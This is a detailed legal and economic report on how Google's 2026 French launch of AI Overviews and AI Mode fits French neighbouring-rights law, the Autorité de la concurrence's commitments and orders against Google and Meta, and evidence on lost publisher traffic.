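The deputies' 2025 bill to amend Article L.218-4 deals with bargaining and does not change the scope of the right. It provides for a decree listing the data that platforms must supply, which looks compatible with the *Meta* judgment if the list is limited to what is needed to calculate payment. Letting the Paris commercial court rule on the amount is also compatible, as long as a platform can still stop using the content and owe nothing for the future. The ban on restricting the display of articles during negotiations is harder to reconcile with the judgment, because it removes a platform's freedom to withdraw. The best argument for the ban is that it would last only as long as the talks and would not oblige anyone to sign.

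In December 2025, senators tabled a bill to address the problem of proof. Under the bill, an AI provider would be presumed to have used a protected work if some indication made this plausible, unless it proved otherwise. The presumption would cover neighbouring rights as well as copyright.

The presumption would help publishers most with training, where only the AI company knows what went into the model. Like Company ran into this difficulty with its training claim. With grounding, the answer often names or links to the article, and the AI company can check which pages it fetched. In either case, the presumption would establish only that the AI company had used the article. A newspaper that relied on it to prove training could still lose under Szpunar's reading, in which training is outside the press publishers' right and generally lawful unless the publisher has opted out. The presumption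 would make no difference for the Valbrune paraphrase, because nobody would doubt its source.

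## July 2026: AI Overviews and AI Mode arrive in France

Google brought AI answers to its French search engine on 22 July 2026, while the Court of Justice was still considering whether a chatbot's answer can infringe the press publishers' right.

### How the two features work

AI Overviews relies on grounding, as Bard did. Google's Gemini language model writes a short summary, labelled "Aperçu IA" in French, from pages the search engine has found, and links to its sources. The summary appears below the search bar and above the links to web pages, according to Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026). People had to choose to open Bard, but anyone who searches on Google may now get an AI answer without asking for one.

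AI Mode lets users converse with the search engine by asking follow-up questions about its answers. Both AI Mode and AI Overviews place the ordinary links below the AI text, according to the agency report in La Télé's *Les quotidiens français attaquent Google sur les résumés IA en France* (2026).

The analytics company Sistrix studied 100 million German searches and found Google's AI summaries on about 20% of them, according to *AI Overviews en France* (2026), a special issue on the launch from the trade publication mind Media. In 78% of those cases, the summary appeared above the ordinary results. Longer searches produce summaries more often. In American data from the Pew Research Center, 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more.

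The French telecoms regulator, Arcep (2026), found that AI services generally show only a few sources for each answer and that their criteria for choosing them remain largely opaque. A test of 25,000 queries on Google France, reported in BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026), found that the summaries cited Wikipedia more often than all French press titles together. Among press titles, they cited celebrity and women's magazines most. These results fit Google's old argument that news is a small part of search, but they cover queries of every kind, and the local paper may be the only source for a question about yesterday's council meeting.

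### Why France waited

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, and in eight EU countries and Switzerland in March 2025. By October 2025 it was available in every EU member state except France, where it was delayed for regulatory reasons, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

Google never said publicly what those reasons were. In a Euronews (2025) report, a senior executive spoke of regulatory uncertainty across Europe, and one official said that a French launch was "not impossible". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, found that product experts on Google's support forum had told a traveller in May 2026 that the summaries were missing in France because of regional restrictions. At the launch, Google's head in France, Sébastien Missoffe, was hardly more specific, saying, "There were regulatory blocks in place that we believe have now been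 removed" (translated by Sortiraparis, 2026).

EU rules alone can't explain the delay, because they also apply in Germany and Spain. Unlike them, France had the 2022 commitments and an authority that had already fined Google twice over press content. On launch day, CPA, GESTE and SPIIL, three trade bodies for online publishers and digital marketing firms, wrote in *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026) that the commitments had "very probably" held the features back for several months.

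That is their inference, but Google's actions that summer support it. Before launching AI Overviews in France, Google wrote to publishers, offered to pay them for the summaries and released a separate opt-out. These steps addressed the Autorité's two objections to Bard, the secrecy and the lack of a way to refuse. They also addressed payment, which the 2024 decision had left open. Those three issues were probably the obstacles Missoffe had in mind.

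His "we believe" suggests that Google was relying on its own judgement, and there is no sign that the Autorité had approved the launch. MLex's *Google under scrutiny by French antitrust watchdog over AI Overviews* reports that the Autorité's president, Benoît Cœuré, told journalists it was looking at the feature.

### The terms Google offered

Google announced the launch in a letter to about 450 French publishers. Stephanie Himoff, an executive at the advertising company Teads, dates the letter to 29 June in a column, Journal du Net's *AI Overviews en France* (2026). The same date appears in Senthor's *Google AI Overviews arrives in France in summer 2026* (2026) as the day *Ouest-France* revealed it, while a summary of AFP's reporting puts it in early July. Google said that both features would arrive before the end of September and made three promises:

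- publishers could withdraw from the AI features without affecting their ranking in the ordinary results;
- Google would report how often the AI features showed their content;
- content used in the summaries would count towards payment for the neighbouring right.

The promise of payment was a real change, because Google had offered nothing for Bard's use of press articles. It now accepted that AI summaries belonged in the payment calculation, whatever the courts might later decide about the scope of the neighbouring right.

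The amount the summaries would add to publishers' payments is not public. According to the Alliance, Google proposed only to update each publisher's existing licence, and launched the summaries before any transparent negotiation in good faith. The Alliance wanted a "dedicated" payment for the new use. Without a separate figure, publishers would have the same difficulty as with the Showcase offers of 2020. On 12 August, the day after the Alliance went to the Autorité, Journal du Net reported that Google said it had changed how it pays the press.

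Publishers also complained about the lack of notice. The letter had given them the season of the launch but no date. CPA, GESTE and SPIIL said the industry discovered the launch at the same time as users, despite talks with Google in the preceding days.

### What publishers can switch off

The new opt-out is a setting in Search Console, the service site owners use to manage how their sites appear on Google. Google published instructions for it on 20 July, two days before the launch. By default, a site's links and content are included in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but owners can exclude them. According to PPC Land's account of the instructions, exclusion takes effect within one or two days, sometimes longer. The setting doesn't affect a site's ranking or performance among the ordinary links.

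A newspaper that opts out should also keep its extracts and photographs in the ordinary results, since separate tags control those. Publishers could already stay out of the summaries, because Google had said in 2023 that its ordinary search controls also covered AI experiments inside the search engine, but those controls also limited how their pages appeared in ordinary results. The table compares the options.

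| Control | Effect on AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ordinary link | Ordinary extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Console setting | Removes the whole site's content and links | Stays, ranking unchanged | Should stay |
| Text preview tag set to 0 | Withholds the page's text | Stays | Disappears |
| "Noindex" instruction | Removes the page | Disappears | Disappears |
| Google-Extended | None, as it covers model training and the Gemini app | Stays | Stays |

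The Search Console setting is clearly better for publishers than what they had when Bard arrived. But it applies to a whole domain, so a newspaper can't offer its television listings to the summaries and keep its investigations out. It also doesn't stop Google from training models on the site; a separate control, Google-Extended, covers training. According to PPC Land, only some site owners had access to the setting at the French launch.

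Google built the setting because of an order from the British competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, and began testing it on 3 June 2026, the day of the order. The regulator gave Google until 3 March 2027 to let publishers choose page by page.

The Alliance says that opting out reduces publishers' visibility, while Google says that it doesn't affect their ranking. Both can be true. Suppose a regional daily is the first ordinary link for a question about a rail strike. If it opts out, it remains the first link, but Google can still summarise other newspapers' articles and place that summary, with links to them, above it. The daily loses clicks to the summary whether or not it opts out, but opting out also removes its link from the summary.

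Some evidence suggests that a link in the summary is valuable. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that brands cited in AI Overviews received 35% more ordinary clicks than brands that weren't, according to PPC Land. Google may cite brands that people already prefer, so the link may explain only part of the gap. Still, each publisher faces much the same dilemma as in 2019, though the penalty for refusing is smaller because Google would still show the ordinary extract.

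### The 33% to 38% estimate and the 43% forecast

In its request to the Autorité, the Alliance said that Arcom, the French media regulator, had estimated the traffic loss attributable to AI summaries at between 33% and 38% in European markets that already had them.

There appears to be no public account of how Arcom reached that range. PMP Strategy's *Etude sur le modèle économique de l'information en France* (2026), which Arcom and the culture ministry commissioned, gives a much lower estimate, an average loss of 10% and a maximum of 25%. Even this is weak evidence about Europe, because the consultants took the 10% from what American publishers had reported. Their own interviews with more than 30 experts and questionnaires from 52 news producers were mainly meant to find out what news costs to produce and whether it is profitable.

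Without the method, it is also unclear what the 33% to 38% is a percentage of. It could be clicks on searches that show a summary, all visits from Google's search engine, or all visits to a site. Sistrix's German data shows how much this matters. The share of users who clicked on the first ordinary result fell from 27% to 11% when a summary appeared, a drop of 59%, but the average loss of clicks across all search terms, most of which produced no summary, was 6.6%.

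The other widely quoted number, 43%, is how much search traffic publishers expected to lose over three years. It appears to come from the Reuters Institute's survey of media executives, published in January 2026, but on launch day Journal du Net attributed it to the institute's "Digital News" report, published in June. In her September column, Himoff presents it as the institute's own prediction for the most exposed publishers. The figure is a useful measure of how worried publishers were, but it isn't evidence that they have lost any traffic.

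### Clicks with and without a summary

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from a randomised experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, described in ProMarket. They studied 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers and hid AI Overviews from some of them. With summaries, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. Because people were assigned at random, differences in what they were searching for can't explain these changes. Those who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches.

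In this experiment, websites lost visits but clicks on Google's own advertisements didn't change, which is relevant to the long-running dispute over revenue.

Other studies compare searches that happened to show a summary with searches that didn't. Pew followed 900 American users and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without. They ended their browsing after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without. Ahrefs, which sells search data, compared 300,000 search terms and estimated in April 2025 that the first ordinary result lost 34.5% of its clicks when a summary appeared. In later work, it estimated the loss at 58%.

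These comparisons probably mix the effect of the summary with the effect of the kind of question that triggers one. Someone who asks for a definition may never have intended to read a whole article. Seer Interactive found that between June 2024 and September 2025, click rates fell by 61% on searches with AI Overviews and by 41% on searches without them, so something besides the summaries was reducing clicks.

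*Le Temps*, a Swiss daily, is a closer comparison for French newspapers because it publishes in French and about half its readers are in France. Google launched AI Overviews in Switzerland in March 2025. The newspaper found that Search Console didn't help, so it sampled the searches that brought it the most readers and checked which ones triggered a summary. For the same news search, the share of users who clicked through to *Le Temps* fell from 7.2% to 4.3%, a 40% drop that is very close to the experimental result.

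But only about 13.5% of the newspaper's news searches triggered a summary. If those searches were otherwise typical, a 40% drop in clicks from them would reduce its total clicks from news searches by about 5%. Summaries were more common on practical and timeless subjects, where the share of searches showing one rose from 14% to 17% in a year, and rare on searches for the newspaper's name. Its total traffic stayed at around 15 million page views a month, partly because of more visits from Discover, and it saw no effect on advertising revenue.

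Traffic figures from abroad are worse. Chartbeat, which measures audiences for thousands of media sites, recorded a 33% fall in page views from Google Search between November 2024 and November 2025. Over the two years to March 2026, small publishers lost 60% of their Google Search traffic, medium ones 47% and large ones 22%. These figures reflect every cause of decline, from changes in Google's ranking to readers moving to chatbots. Chartbeat also found that total weekly page views, which include traffic from all sources, fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, a year with fewer big elections.

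### French traffic since the launch

Ahrefs compared 963 websites over the 28 days before the French launch and the nine days after it. Fernandez (2026), in *AI Overviews*, reports that the median site lost 8.8% of its clicks and the median site with a ".fr" address lost 12.3%. Nine days at the end of July are a poor test, because people were leaving on holiday and the football World Cup had just finished. However, the click rate fell by 23.1% for sites where more than 20% of searches triggered a summary, against 5.7% for the whole sample. Holidays alone would explain this pattern only if they affected the same sites most.

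A longer comparison is less favourable to the publishers' case. *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (Smyrnaios, 2026) used Similarweb estimates to track traffic to seven French and six British news sites from July 2025 to September 2026. Britain had the AI features throughout. If the launch had caused a sharp drop in France, the French sites should have lost traffic relative to the British ones.

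In September 2026, the median French site had 22.1% fewer visits than a year earlier, a smaller fall than the median British site's 26.6%. For visits from search alone, the falls were 26.4% and 31.6%. The French decline began in April, three months before AI Overviews and AI Mode launched in France, when Google changed its ranking system and 239 French domains lost positions while 17 gained them.

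The comparison covers only thirteen sites, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. The French sites did worse than the British ones on search visits by seven percentage points in July and ten in August, but did better in September. Smyrnaios declines to draw a conclusion from such unstable figures.

He also examined 161 search queries that brought readers to three large French news sites. The share of clicks from queries with an AI Overview rose from 0.3% in July to 19% by September. But none of the twelve queries that triggered one was about current events. They included "facebook", "meteo paris" and "pain perdu" (French toast). AI Overviews appeared on queries that produced 61.4% of the clicks from people looking for a particular brand or service, but only 2.9% of the clicks from people looking for information.

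A newspaper can still lose money this way. The query "programme tv" brought *Le Figaro* 361,000 clicks in September, while its ten largest information queries together brought 260,000. Such visits help pay for reporting even though they have little to do with it. Smyrnaios's method may also understate the summaries' reach, since a query counts for less once a summary has taken most of its clicks.

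Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of the Le Monde group, said the group's audience had not dropped suddenly, according to Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*. The Alliance, which had made the complaint, also reported no massive impact at first. The advertising technology company Pubstack, however, cites an estimate by The Media Leader, based on early market analyses, that traffic had fallen 17% one month after the launch.

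So far, the French evidence suggests that sites have lost some clicks on searches that show AI summaries, but much less than a third of all their traffic. That could change if Google extends the summaries to Discover, as it has in the United States. The consultant Virginie Clève told mind Media that Discover supplies 75% to 90% of the traffic that editorial sites get from Google's search, news and Discover services. Smyrnaios estimates that ordinary search brings in between a third and nearly half of his titles' total audience. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and they imply very different levels of exposure to the current launch.

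### Google's reply

Google disputes that its search engine sends less traffic to websites and says the clicks it sends are "more qualified". It argues that people who only wanted a quick fact stop at the summary, while those who click are more interested and worth more to the publisher.

PPC Land (2026) reports that Agarwal and Sen found no measurable difference in engagement between the extra visits that appeared without summaries and the other visits. This counts against the idea that the summaries remove only casual readers, because the extra visits should then have been of lower quality.

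Data from the analytics company Piano are more favourable to Google. Its media clients' traffic from search fell by 36% in 2025, but their revenue fell by only 16%, and revenue from new subscriptions per visitor arriving from search rose by 31%. The lost readers therefore brought in less revenue on average than those who stayed. However, growth in other sources of traffic also offset some of the loss, and a 16% fall in revenue is still serious for a newspaper.

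Google could do the most to settle the question. Since June 2026, Search Console has shown publishers how often the AI features display their pages, broken down by country. It doesn't give a separate count of the resulting clicks or a click rate, so a French newspaper can see that a summary used its article but not how many readers then came to its site. Google's promise of transparency also covered only how often its AI features show a publisher's content.

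## July and August 2026: the order against Meta and the Alliance's request about Google

On 8 July 2026, two weeks before Google launched its AI features in France, the Alliance won an interim order from the Autorité against Meta, Facebook's owner. The order required Meta to resume payment talks with French publishers and give them the figures they needed. The Alliance cited it when it went to the Autorité about Google on 11 August.

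### Meta's expired agreements

The Alliance signed a framework agreement with Meta on 24 December 2021. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) describes the terms but keeps the amounts confidential. The agreement included two licences. Under one, Meta paid for press content on its existing services. Under the other, which was worth much more, it paid publishers to supply Facebook News, a tab separate from the main feed, and to let it use their brands. Meta also paid a lump sum for the period since the 2019 law took effect.

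Meta ranked each title against other eligible French sites by the number of followers of its Facebook pages, monthly mobile visits to its site and, for the first licence, likes, comments and other reactions to its posts. Each ranking put the title in a band with a fixed amount, which was higher for general news titles. Meta added these amounts to set the title's payment.

None of this depended on Meta's revenue, which Article L.218-4 makes the starting point. The Alliance's board knew this when it considered the deal. A presentation from October 2021 listed what the Alliance had conceded in return for a large total: incomplete figures on Facebook's French revenue, flat sums with no direct link to that revenue, and only partial transparency about the criteria. These concessions did little harm while Meta was paying, but they left publishers with no formula to use when the contract ended.

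Meta closed Facebook News in France in December 2023. The larger licence expired at the end of 2024 and the smaller one on 31 January 2025. The collecting society DVP reached its own agreement with Meta only in June 2024, and it no longer received payments for uses after 2024.

New talks with the Alliance had begun in September 2024. In January 2025 Meta offered to extend the smaller licence for three months on the same terms. The Alliance refused, partly because the extension left out the licence that had brought in most of the money.

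Meta made four financial offers during the talks. It based the first on an experiment in which Facebook temporarily showed plain links instead of links with previews. This had some legal logic, because publishers cannot forbid plain links and the preview is roughly what their right covers. But Meta ran the platform and held the data, as Google had with its "Snippet Experiment". A short test could also miss users who gradually lose interest once news looks less inviting.

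The Alliance complained that Meta was offering far less than before. A lower offer alone is weak evidence of abuse, since most of Meta's earlier payments had been for a service that no longer existed. The Autorité focused on how Meta had arrived at its figures.

### The order of 8 July

The DVP had complained on 16 July 2025, according to the parallel decision by the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), 26-MC-02. The Alliance followed on 16 September. The Autorité heard the two cases on 20 and 21 April 2026 and decided both on 8 July.

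The Autorité de la concurrence considered Meta likely to hold a dominant position in personal social networking, because Facebook has far more users than its competitors and Meta's platforms serve an unusually wide range of needs. As with Google in 2020, it suspected two abuses: imposing unfair terms and circumventing the 2019 law. According to the Autorité, Meta had pressed its own valuation method without considering the alternatives that the Alliance and the DVP proposed, and had refused to supply necessary information or had supplied it late and in poor condition.

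Meta would negotiate only about content that users posted on Facebook, and excluded all its other services that showed press content. The Autorité thought this could weaken the law. Meanwhile, Meta was paying for news for its chatbot, Meta AI, under separate partnerships with the Le Monde group, announced in December 2025, and *Le Figaro*, announced in March 2026. But it paid the members of the Alliance and the DVP nothing for the neighbouring right.

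The Autorité based its finding of serious and immediate harm on that missing income. Meta had kept displaying press content without paying since early 2025, and many publishers and agencies were already in a precarious position. Between 2019 and 2024, press advertising revenue had fallen by about 5% a year, while social networks' advertising revenue had grown by 18% a year. Because the Alliance had refused the extension, Meta could argue that publishers had caused part of the loss themselves, but that argument covered only three months and only the smaller licence.

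Under the two decisions, Meta had to:

- negotiate in good faith, using transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, over its use of press content since the beginning of 2025;
- give the complainants the information listed in the decisions within 15 days;
- avoid downgrading the display of their members' content on any of its online services during the talks;
- keep the talks from affecting its other business with publishers and agencies;
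- report regularly to the Autorité on its compliance.

The 15-day deadline addressed a problem from the 2020 talks, when some of Google's figures arrived too late to be useful.

The order lasts until the Autorité decides the main complaints, but the Autorité said it might reconsider if the law changed. Parliament was already considering the deputies' bill on neighbouring rights, which the Assemblée nationale had passed on 26 March 2026 and the Senate had amended on 16 June. Under the amended text, publishers could ask Arcom to demand data from a platform and, if talks failed, to set the payment. A joint committee of the two houses had yet to examine the bill when the Autorité ruled.

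### Meta's appeal

Meta appealed against both decisions on 6 August. The Paris Court of Appeal heard the appeals on 17 September and dismissed them on 29 October. Digital Policy Alert lists the ruling on the Alliance's order as case 26/12580, and the DVP's case is 26/12581. The appeals took twelve weeks, although the court is supposed to rule on interim measures within a month.

The court agreed that Meta's methods for working out payments "may constitute an abuse of a dominant position", according to a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said the company was disappointed and considering its next steps, but would continue to comply and negotiate in good faith.

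Gide (2026), the law firm that represented the DVP, gives a fuller account of the parallel judgment. The court held that competition law applies to these negotiations even though a specific law governs the neighbouring right. It criticised Meta's opaque and incomplete information and methods, which could lead to payments "largely disconnected from the actual use of press content". It found all the injunctions proportionate and ordered Meta to pay the DVP €40,000 towards its legal costs.

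The court held that Meta's conduct had directly harmed publishers by preventing them from judging what a fair payment would be, and therefore from earning money from their right. This reasoning could help publishers in cases against other platforms, because they would not have to show that they lost readers, only that the platform's conduct prevented them from working out what their content was worth.

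Publishers have also obtained data and payment orders without using competition law. AFP brought urgent proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in the ordinary courts, where it did not have to prove that X dominated any market. Spitz reports that on 25 September 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered X to pay for the neighbouring right and supply the information needed to calculate the amount. AFP sought only payment and information, whereas the order against Meta also protects the display of publishers' content during the talks.

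### The request of 11 August

*La Lettre* reported on 31 July that the Alliance was preparing a case, according to mind Media, which also said the Alliance was working with the law firm FTPA. A source close to the publishers told mind Media that Google's midsummer launch was "almost a provocation" to the Autorité.

The Alliance set out its position in a public statement, which appears in English in *Google's AI services* (2026) by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. The Alliance said it objected to Google's method, not to the innovation itself. By its account, Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode before starting transparent, good-faith negotiations and offered publishers only an update to their existing licences. It said publishers' only alternative was a technical withdrawal that would reduce their visibility. The Alliance argued that Google had breached the 2022 commitments by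 introducing new uses of press content without prior authorisation or a dedicated payment.

The main disagreement was over the words "prior" and "dedicated". Google had already told publishers in its pre-launch letter that it would count AI summaries towards their payments, but the Alliance wanted it to agree terms before using the content and to put a separate price on the new use. The Alliance's president, Marc Feuillée, who is also chief executive of *Le Figaro*, said publishers were not asking for innovation to stop but for its value to be shared.

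The Alliance also quoted the Autorité's president, Benoît Cœuré, as saying at the press conference on the Meta order that protected content used by AI Overviews "must be subject to remuneration". If the quotation is accurate, Google knew his view two weeks before the launch. But a remark to journalists does not bind the college that decides cases, and Google could argue that a reworded summary uses no "protected content".

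Other press groups were also considering action. The magazine publishers' union, SEPM, was already in a legal dispute with Google over the neighbouring right. It objected that Google was now producing information itself, and cited a Munich court's ruling of 28 May 2026 that AI Overviews are Google's own content. The German case concerned defamation liability, as PPC Land points out, and the ruling may not help publishers much on payment. If the summary is Google's own text, Google can argue that it has not reproduced the publishers' text.

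The specialist press federation, FNPS, said the Autorité would be justified in opening a case on its own initiative without waiting. According to mind Media, some publishers were studying individual claims for damages.

### Enforcement, interim measures or both

The Alliance's filing is not public. In its statement, the Alliance asks the Autorité to make Google respect the 2022 commitments and does not mention interim measures. PPC Land treats the request as an attempt to enforce existing obligations, not as a new abuse case.

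Other reports point to a broader aim. Landauro reports for Reuters, in *French press body asks competition watchdog to take action over Google AI*, that the Alliance called for a decision similar to the Meta order. The Next Web's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* describes the publishers as borrowing the same "playbook". mind Media reports that the press unions accuse Google of breaching its commitments and abusing its dominant position. It adds that the Autorité can order interim measures quickly, but does not say that the Alliance asked for them.

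The Alliance has therefore certainly asked for enforcement, while a request for interim measures is plausible but unconfirmed. The two procedures require different evidence.

| | Enforcing the commitments | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| What the case must show | Google broke a commitment | A probable abuse, with serious and immediate harm |
| What the Autorité can impose | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Urgent orders, such as an order to negotiate or supply data |
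| How long it took before | Eight months from inquiry to fine in 2023–24, with a settlement | Under five months against Google in 2019–20; nearly ten on the Alliance's complaint against Meta |

An order like the one against Meta would suit the Alliance because it would require Google to resume negotiations and hand over its data by a deadline. The court's reasoning on Meta would also help if publishers cannot tell what their content is worth in an AI summary. But an emergency is harder to prove against Google, because Meta had stopped paying altogether, while Google has licences with publishers and has offered to count the AI features in its payments. The Alliance's other evidence of harm, Arcom's estimate of lost traffic, is based on figures from other countries, and French traffic figures since the launch are much less clear.

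Time also matters because the first term of the commitments ends on 27 July 2027. If the Autorité took as long as it did over the Alliance's complaint against Meta, it would decide in early June 2027, less than two months before that date. If it moved as fast as it did in 2020, it would decide around the end of December 2026.

### Google's revised payment method

Google replied on the day of the announcement. It said it had reassessed its payments to the press to take account of the "display of protected content" in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Euronews reported. It also told Franceinfo that publishers could choose whether to appear in these features.

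When Google settled the Bard case, it stated that its explanations to publishers left open whether the chatbot used protected content. In August 2026, however, it referred to such content as something its AI features display. Publishers are likely to quote this phrase, though it is not a clear admission, because Google may have meant only that it would pay for any protected content that happened to appear.

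Journal du Net reported in its headline the next day that Google had changed its payment method after the press went to the Autorité. The complaint is unlikely to have caused the change, though the headline suggests it did. Google said it had already updated the method, and the Alliance's own statement objected to a proposal to update existing licences. Google probably made the revision between its letter to publishers in the early summer and the complaint. Tyto's *AI Dispute Adds Heat to a Harsh Summer for the French Press* (2026), a briefing from a public relations agency, reports Google as saying that it had notified publishers and proposed a new payment model, which publishers can still reject.

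Google does not appear to have published the new formula, its rate or the date it applies from. The revision is separate from the changes Google promised in the 2024 settlement.

Counting AI summaries may not increase payments to the press. In the Autorité's 2024 illustration of Google's method, a page that earned €1 and showed ten results, three of them from the press, contributed €0.30 to the total from which Google calculated its payments. If Google added a summary with links to four sources, one of them a newspaper, and counted those links as extra results, the page would have fourteen results, four of them from the press. If the page still earned €1, its contribution would fall slightly, to about €0.286.

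This case is invented, and Google may use a different calculation. In it, the press gains only if newspapers make up a larger share of the summary's sources than of the ordinary results, if Google gives the summary more weight, or if the page earns more from advertising.

The data Google must supply under the commitments would not let publishers check which calculation it uses. The list Google has applied since 31 March 2026 includes nothing specific to AI answers. One item requires Google to explain how its search algorithms lead it to display protected content. Publishers could argue that this covers AI summaries, but an explanation would not show how often Google used their articles or how much it earned.

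Changes made in the yearly review of the list take effect on 1 February of the following year, or on a later date that the Autorité approves. Unless Google volunteers a new set of figures on AI summaries sooner, publishers could not receive one under the normal timetable until at least February 2027, more than six months after the launch.

The Alliance does not appear to have responded publicly to Google's statement about the revised method. When it announced the complaint, it had said that going to the Autorité in no way ruled out negotiation, according to La Télé.

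### Developments since August

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Autorité had ruled on the request, or that Google and the Alliance had reached an agreement on AI summaries. MLex reported that Cœuré spoke to journalists about looking at AI Overviews but did not announce a formal investigation in those remarks.

The Autorité had already considered the wider problem in an opinion on AI agents published on 17 July, five days before Google's launch. It warned that a single AI answer could satisfy a large share of users' requests and destabilise websites that depend on advertising or subscriptions. It saw a greater risk when a company builds an AI agent into a service it already controls. These warnings are about the market in general, so the Autorité would still need evidence about Google's conduct to act on the Alliance's complaint.

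Google has meanwhile expanded its voluntary licensing. The opinion article *Google paie 400 titres de presse et augmente les liens* (Lecaussin, 2026) reports that Google's "News AI" programme pays more than 400 publications worldwide for the use of their content, and names Axios and CNN among the newest members. Lecaussin argues that the programme and Google's decision to show more links are worth more than fifteen years of litigation.

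The programme shows that Google is willing to buy news for AI products, but a voluntary scheme protects publishers less than a legal right does. In *Le jour d'après*, the newsletter writer sylvaindeaure objects that Google chooses the participants and sets the price in such closed programmes, and that nobody can compare offers. A small regional weekly that Google does not invite has no claim under the programme, but it can ask for negotiations under the 2022 commitments.

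In November 2026 the French culture ministry sent a note to the Court of Justice of the European Union supporting Google, Meta and Microsoft's payments to publishers, according to *La France au secours des éditeurs de presse devant la justice européenne* (Rees, 2026).

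## How the earlier rulings and commitments apply to AI summaries

The Autorité de la concurrence interprets commitments strictly, but also considers their purpose. France's highest civil court approved this method in 2018, as the Autorité noted when it fined Google in 2024. In an older case, a company had to delete clauses from a standard contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal let the authority check whether differently worded clauses had the same effect.

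Google's 2022 commitments do not mention AI summaries. Lawyers have published little on the 2026 dispute and the Alliance's filing is not public, so most arguments on either side are inferences from the commitments and the earlier decisions.

The payment claims also depend on whether an AI answer uses protected content, which the Court of Justice has not yet decided. The claims about information and opt-outs depend much less on that question, because the Autorité left it open when it penalised Google over Bard on both points.

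### Part of Search or a new service

Negotiations under the commitments exclude any Google product or service that did not exist when the publisher completed its request, unless the publisher wants it included. In a statement quoted by La Télé, the Alliance calls AI summaries "new uses" of press content. The draft commitments that the Autorité de la concurrence (2021) put out for comment referred to uses existing at the date of the request, whereas the final version refers to existing products and services. Under the final wording, Google can use articles in a new way within its search engine without creating a new service.

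AI Overviews fits that description well. It appears on the ordinary results page and draws on search results, and publishers can opt out of it in Search Console. Google also treated it as part of Search when it offered to update publishers' existing licences.

The magazine publishers' union, SEPM, sees a more fundamental change, saying in a statement quoted by mind Media that Google had become publishers' direct competitor. That fairly describes the economic change, but the commitments have no separate category for it.

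AI Mode is harder to classify as either part of Search or a new service. It answers in conversation, as Bard did, and the 2024 decision called Bard both "a new service" and "another service" alongside Search. The Autorité could reasonably treat AI Overviews as part of Search and AI Mode as a new service for any publisher that made its request before 22 July 2026.

| Issue | If the feature is part of Search | If it is a new service |
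|---|---|---|
| Place in the talks | Included automatically | Included only if the publisher asks |
| Price | Google can fold it into one payment for existing uses | Existing uses need their own amount, so the AI share becomes visible |
| Existing contracts | The yearly update should cover it | The publisher probably needs a new agreement |
| Refusing the feature | Google can argue that there is no second service to link | The reasoning on Bard applies directly |

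Publishers are in a stronger position to get paid if AI summaries count as part of Search, because Google then has to make an offer for them without a special request. But their demand for a "dedicated" payment has a firmer basis if the summaries are a new service. Google's preferences are roughly the reverse, although its offer to update existing licences has made it harder for it to argue that AI Overviews is outside the talks.

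The question will matter less with time, because both features already exist in France and so count as existing services for any publisher that completes a request today. Alliance members whose agreements date from before June 2022 can make such a request under the seventh commitment, which lets them reopen those agreements.

Publishers that signed later have no express right to reopen their contracts. But in the 2023 settlement, Google promised to include a yearly renewal mechanism in its contracts and to make the yearly update cover every service that shows protected content, so a publisher with a recent contract could raise AI summaries at the next renewal.

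### What Google had to tell publishers

In the Bard case, the Autorité de la concurrence found that Google had prevented publishers from knowing "precisely" how and when it used their content to train and run a new service. The authority said it would make sure Google did not repeat the breach with Bard, Gemini or its other AI services. Publishers can therefore argue that Google must tell them about each AI use of their content, whatever the product.

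Google can reply that the first commitment requires transparent criteria for negotiating payment and contains nothing about announcing products. This is a reasonable reading, and no court has tested the broader one. But the argument is harder to make because Google chose not to contest the finding in 2023 and then promised publishers a written explanation of how Bard used their work.

Google wrote to publishers before the July 2026 French launch, which was much better than telling them nothing about Bard. The letter gave no launch date, but that is probably the weakest of the publishers' complaints. The Autorité's concern about timing in 2024 was that Google had used articles for months without saying so, whereas this time publishers knew about the launch in advance.

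The content of the notice is easier to challenge. On launch day, CPA, GESTE and SPIIL said that Google had not satisfactorily answered their questions about the terms of use, the opt-out or the effect on audiences. They argued that publishers could not make a fully informed choice without that information. Even if a newspaper knows that AI Overviews may cite it, it does not know whether its articles helped train the underlying model or how often Google fetches an article for an answer without linking to it.

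The Autorité said in 2024 that the explanation Google had promised for Bard should cover Gemini. Extending that explanation to AI Overviews and AI Mode would fill most of these gaps. It is not publicly known whether Google has done so.

A claim about uses outside France is also possible, though the Alliance's public statement does not mention it. By October 2025 AI Overviews was running in every other EU country, including Belgium, where many people search in French. Summaries there very probably drew on French newspapers well before the letter of June 2026.

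Google's offers to French publishers include a component for "non-domestic uses", meaning audiences outside France. If Google pays for showing extracts abroad, it seems publishers should also know about AI summaries shown there, even if Google argues that French law does not govern a results page shown in Brussels.

### What a refusal costs

The Search Console setting introduced in July 2026 lets publishers refuse AI summaries while still displaying the content for which they are negotiating payment. They could not do this when Bard launched. The setting largely addresses the breach of Google's sixth commitment found in 2024.

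However, PPC Land reported that only some site owners had access to the setting at the French launch. The others were in a position similar to the one the Autorité condemned over Bard, though they could keep the link by giving up only the extract.

This claim is strong for a French publisher that was negotiating on 22 July without access to the setting. The publisher would need evidence of when the setting appeared in its account, and the breach would last only until then. Google could argue that the sixth commitment concerns its other dealings with the press, and that AI Overviews is part of Search rather than a separate dealing. That defence is weak, because in 2024 the Autorité objected to the effect on publishers' ability to negotiate, and the effect here is similar.

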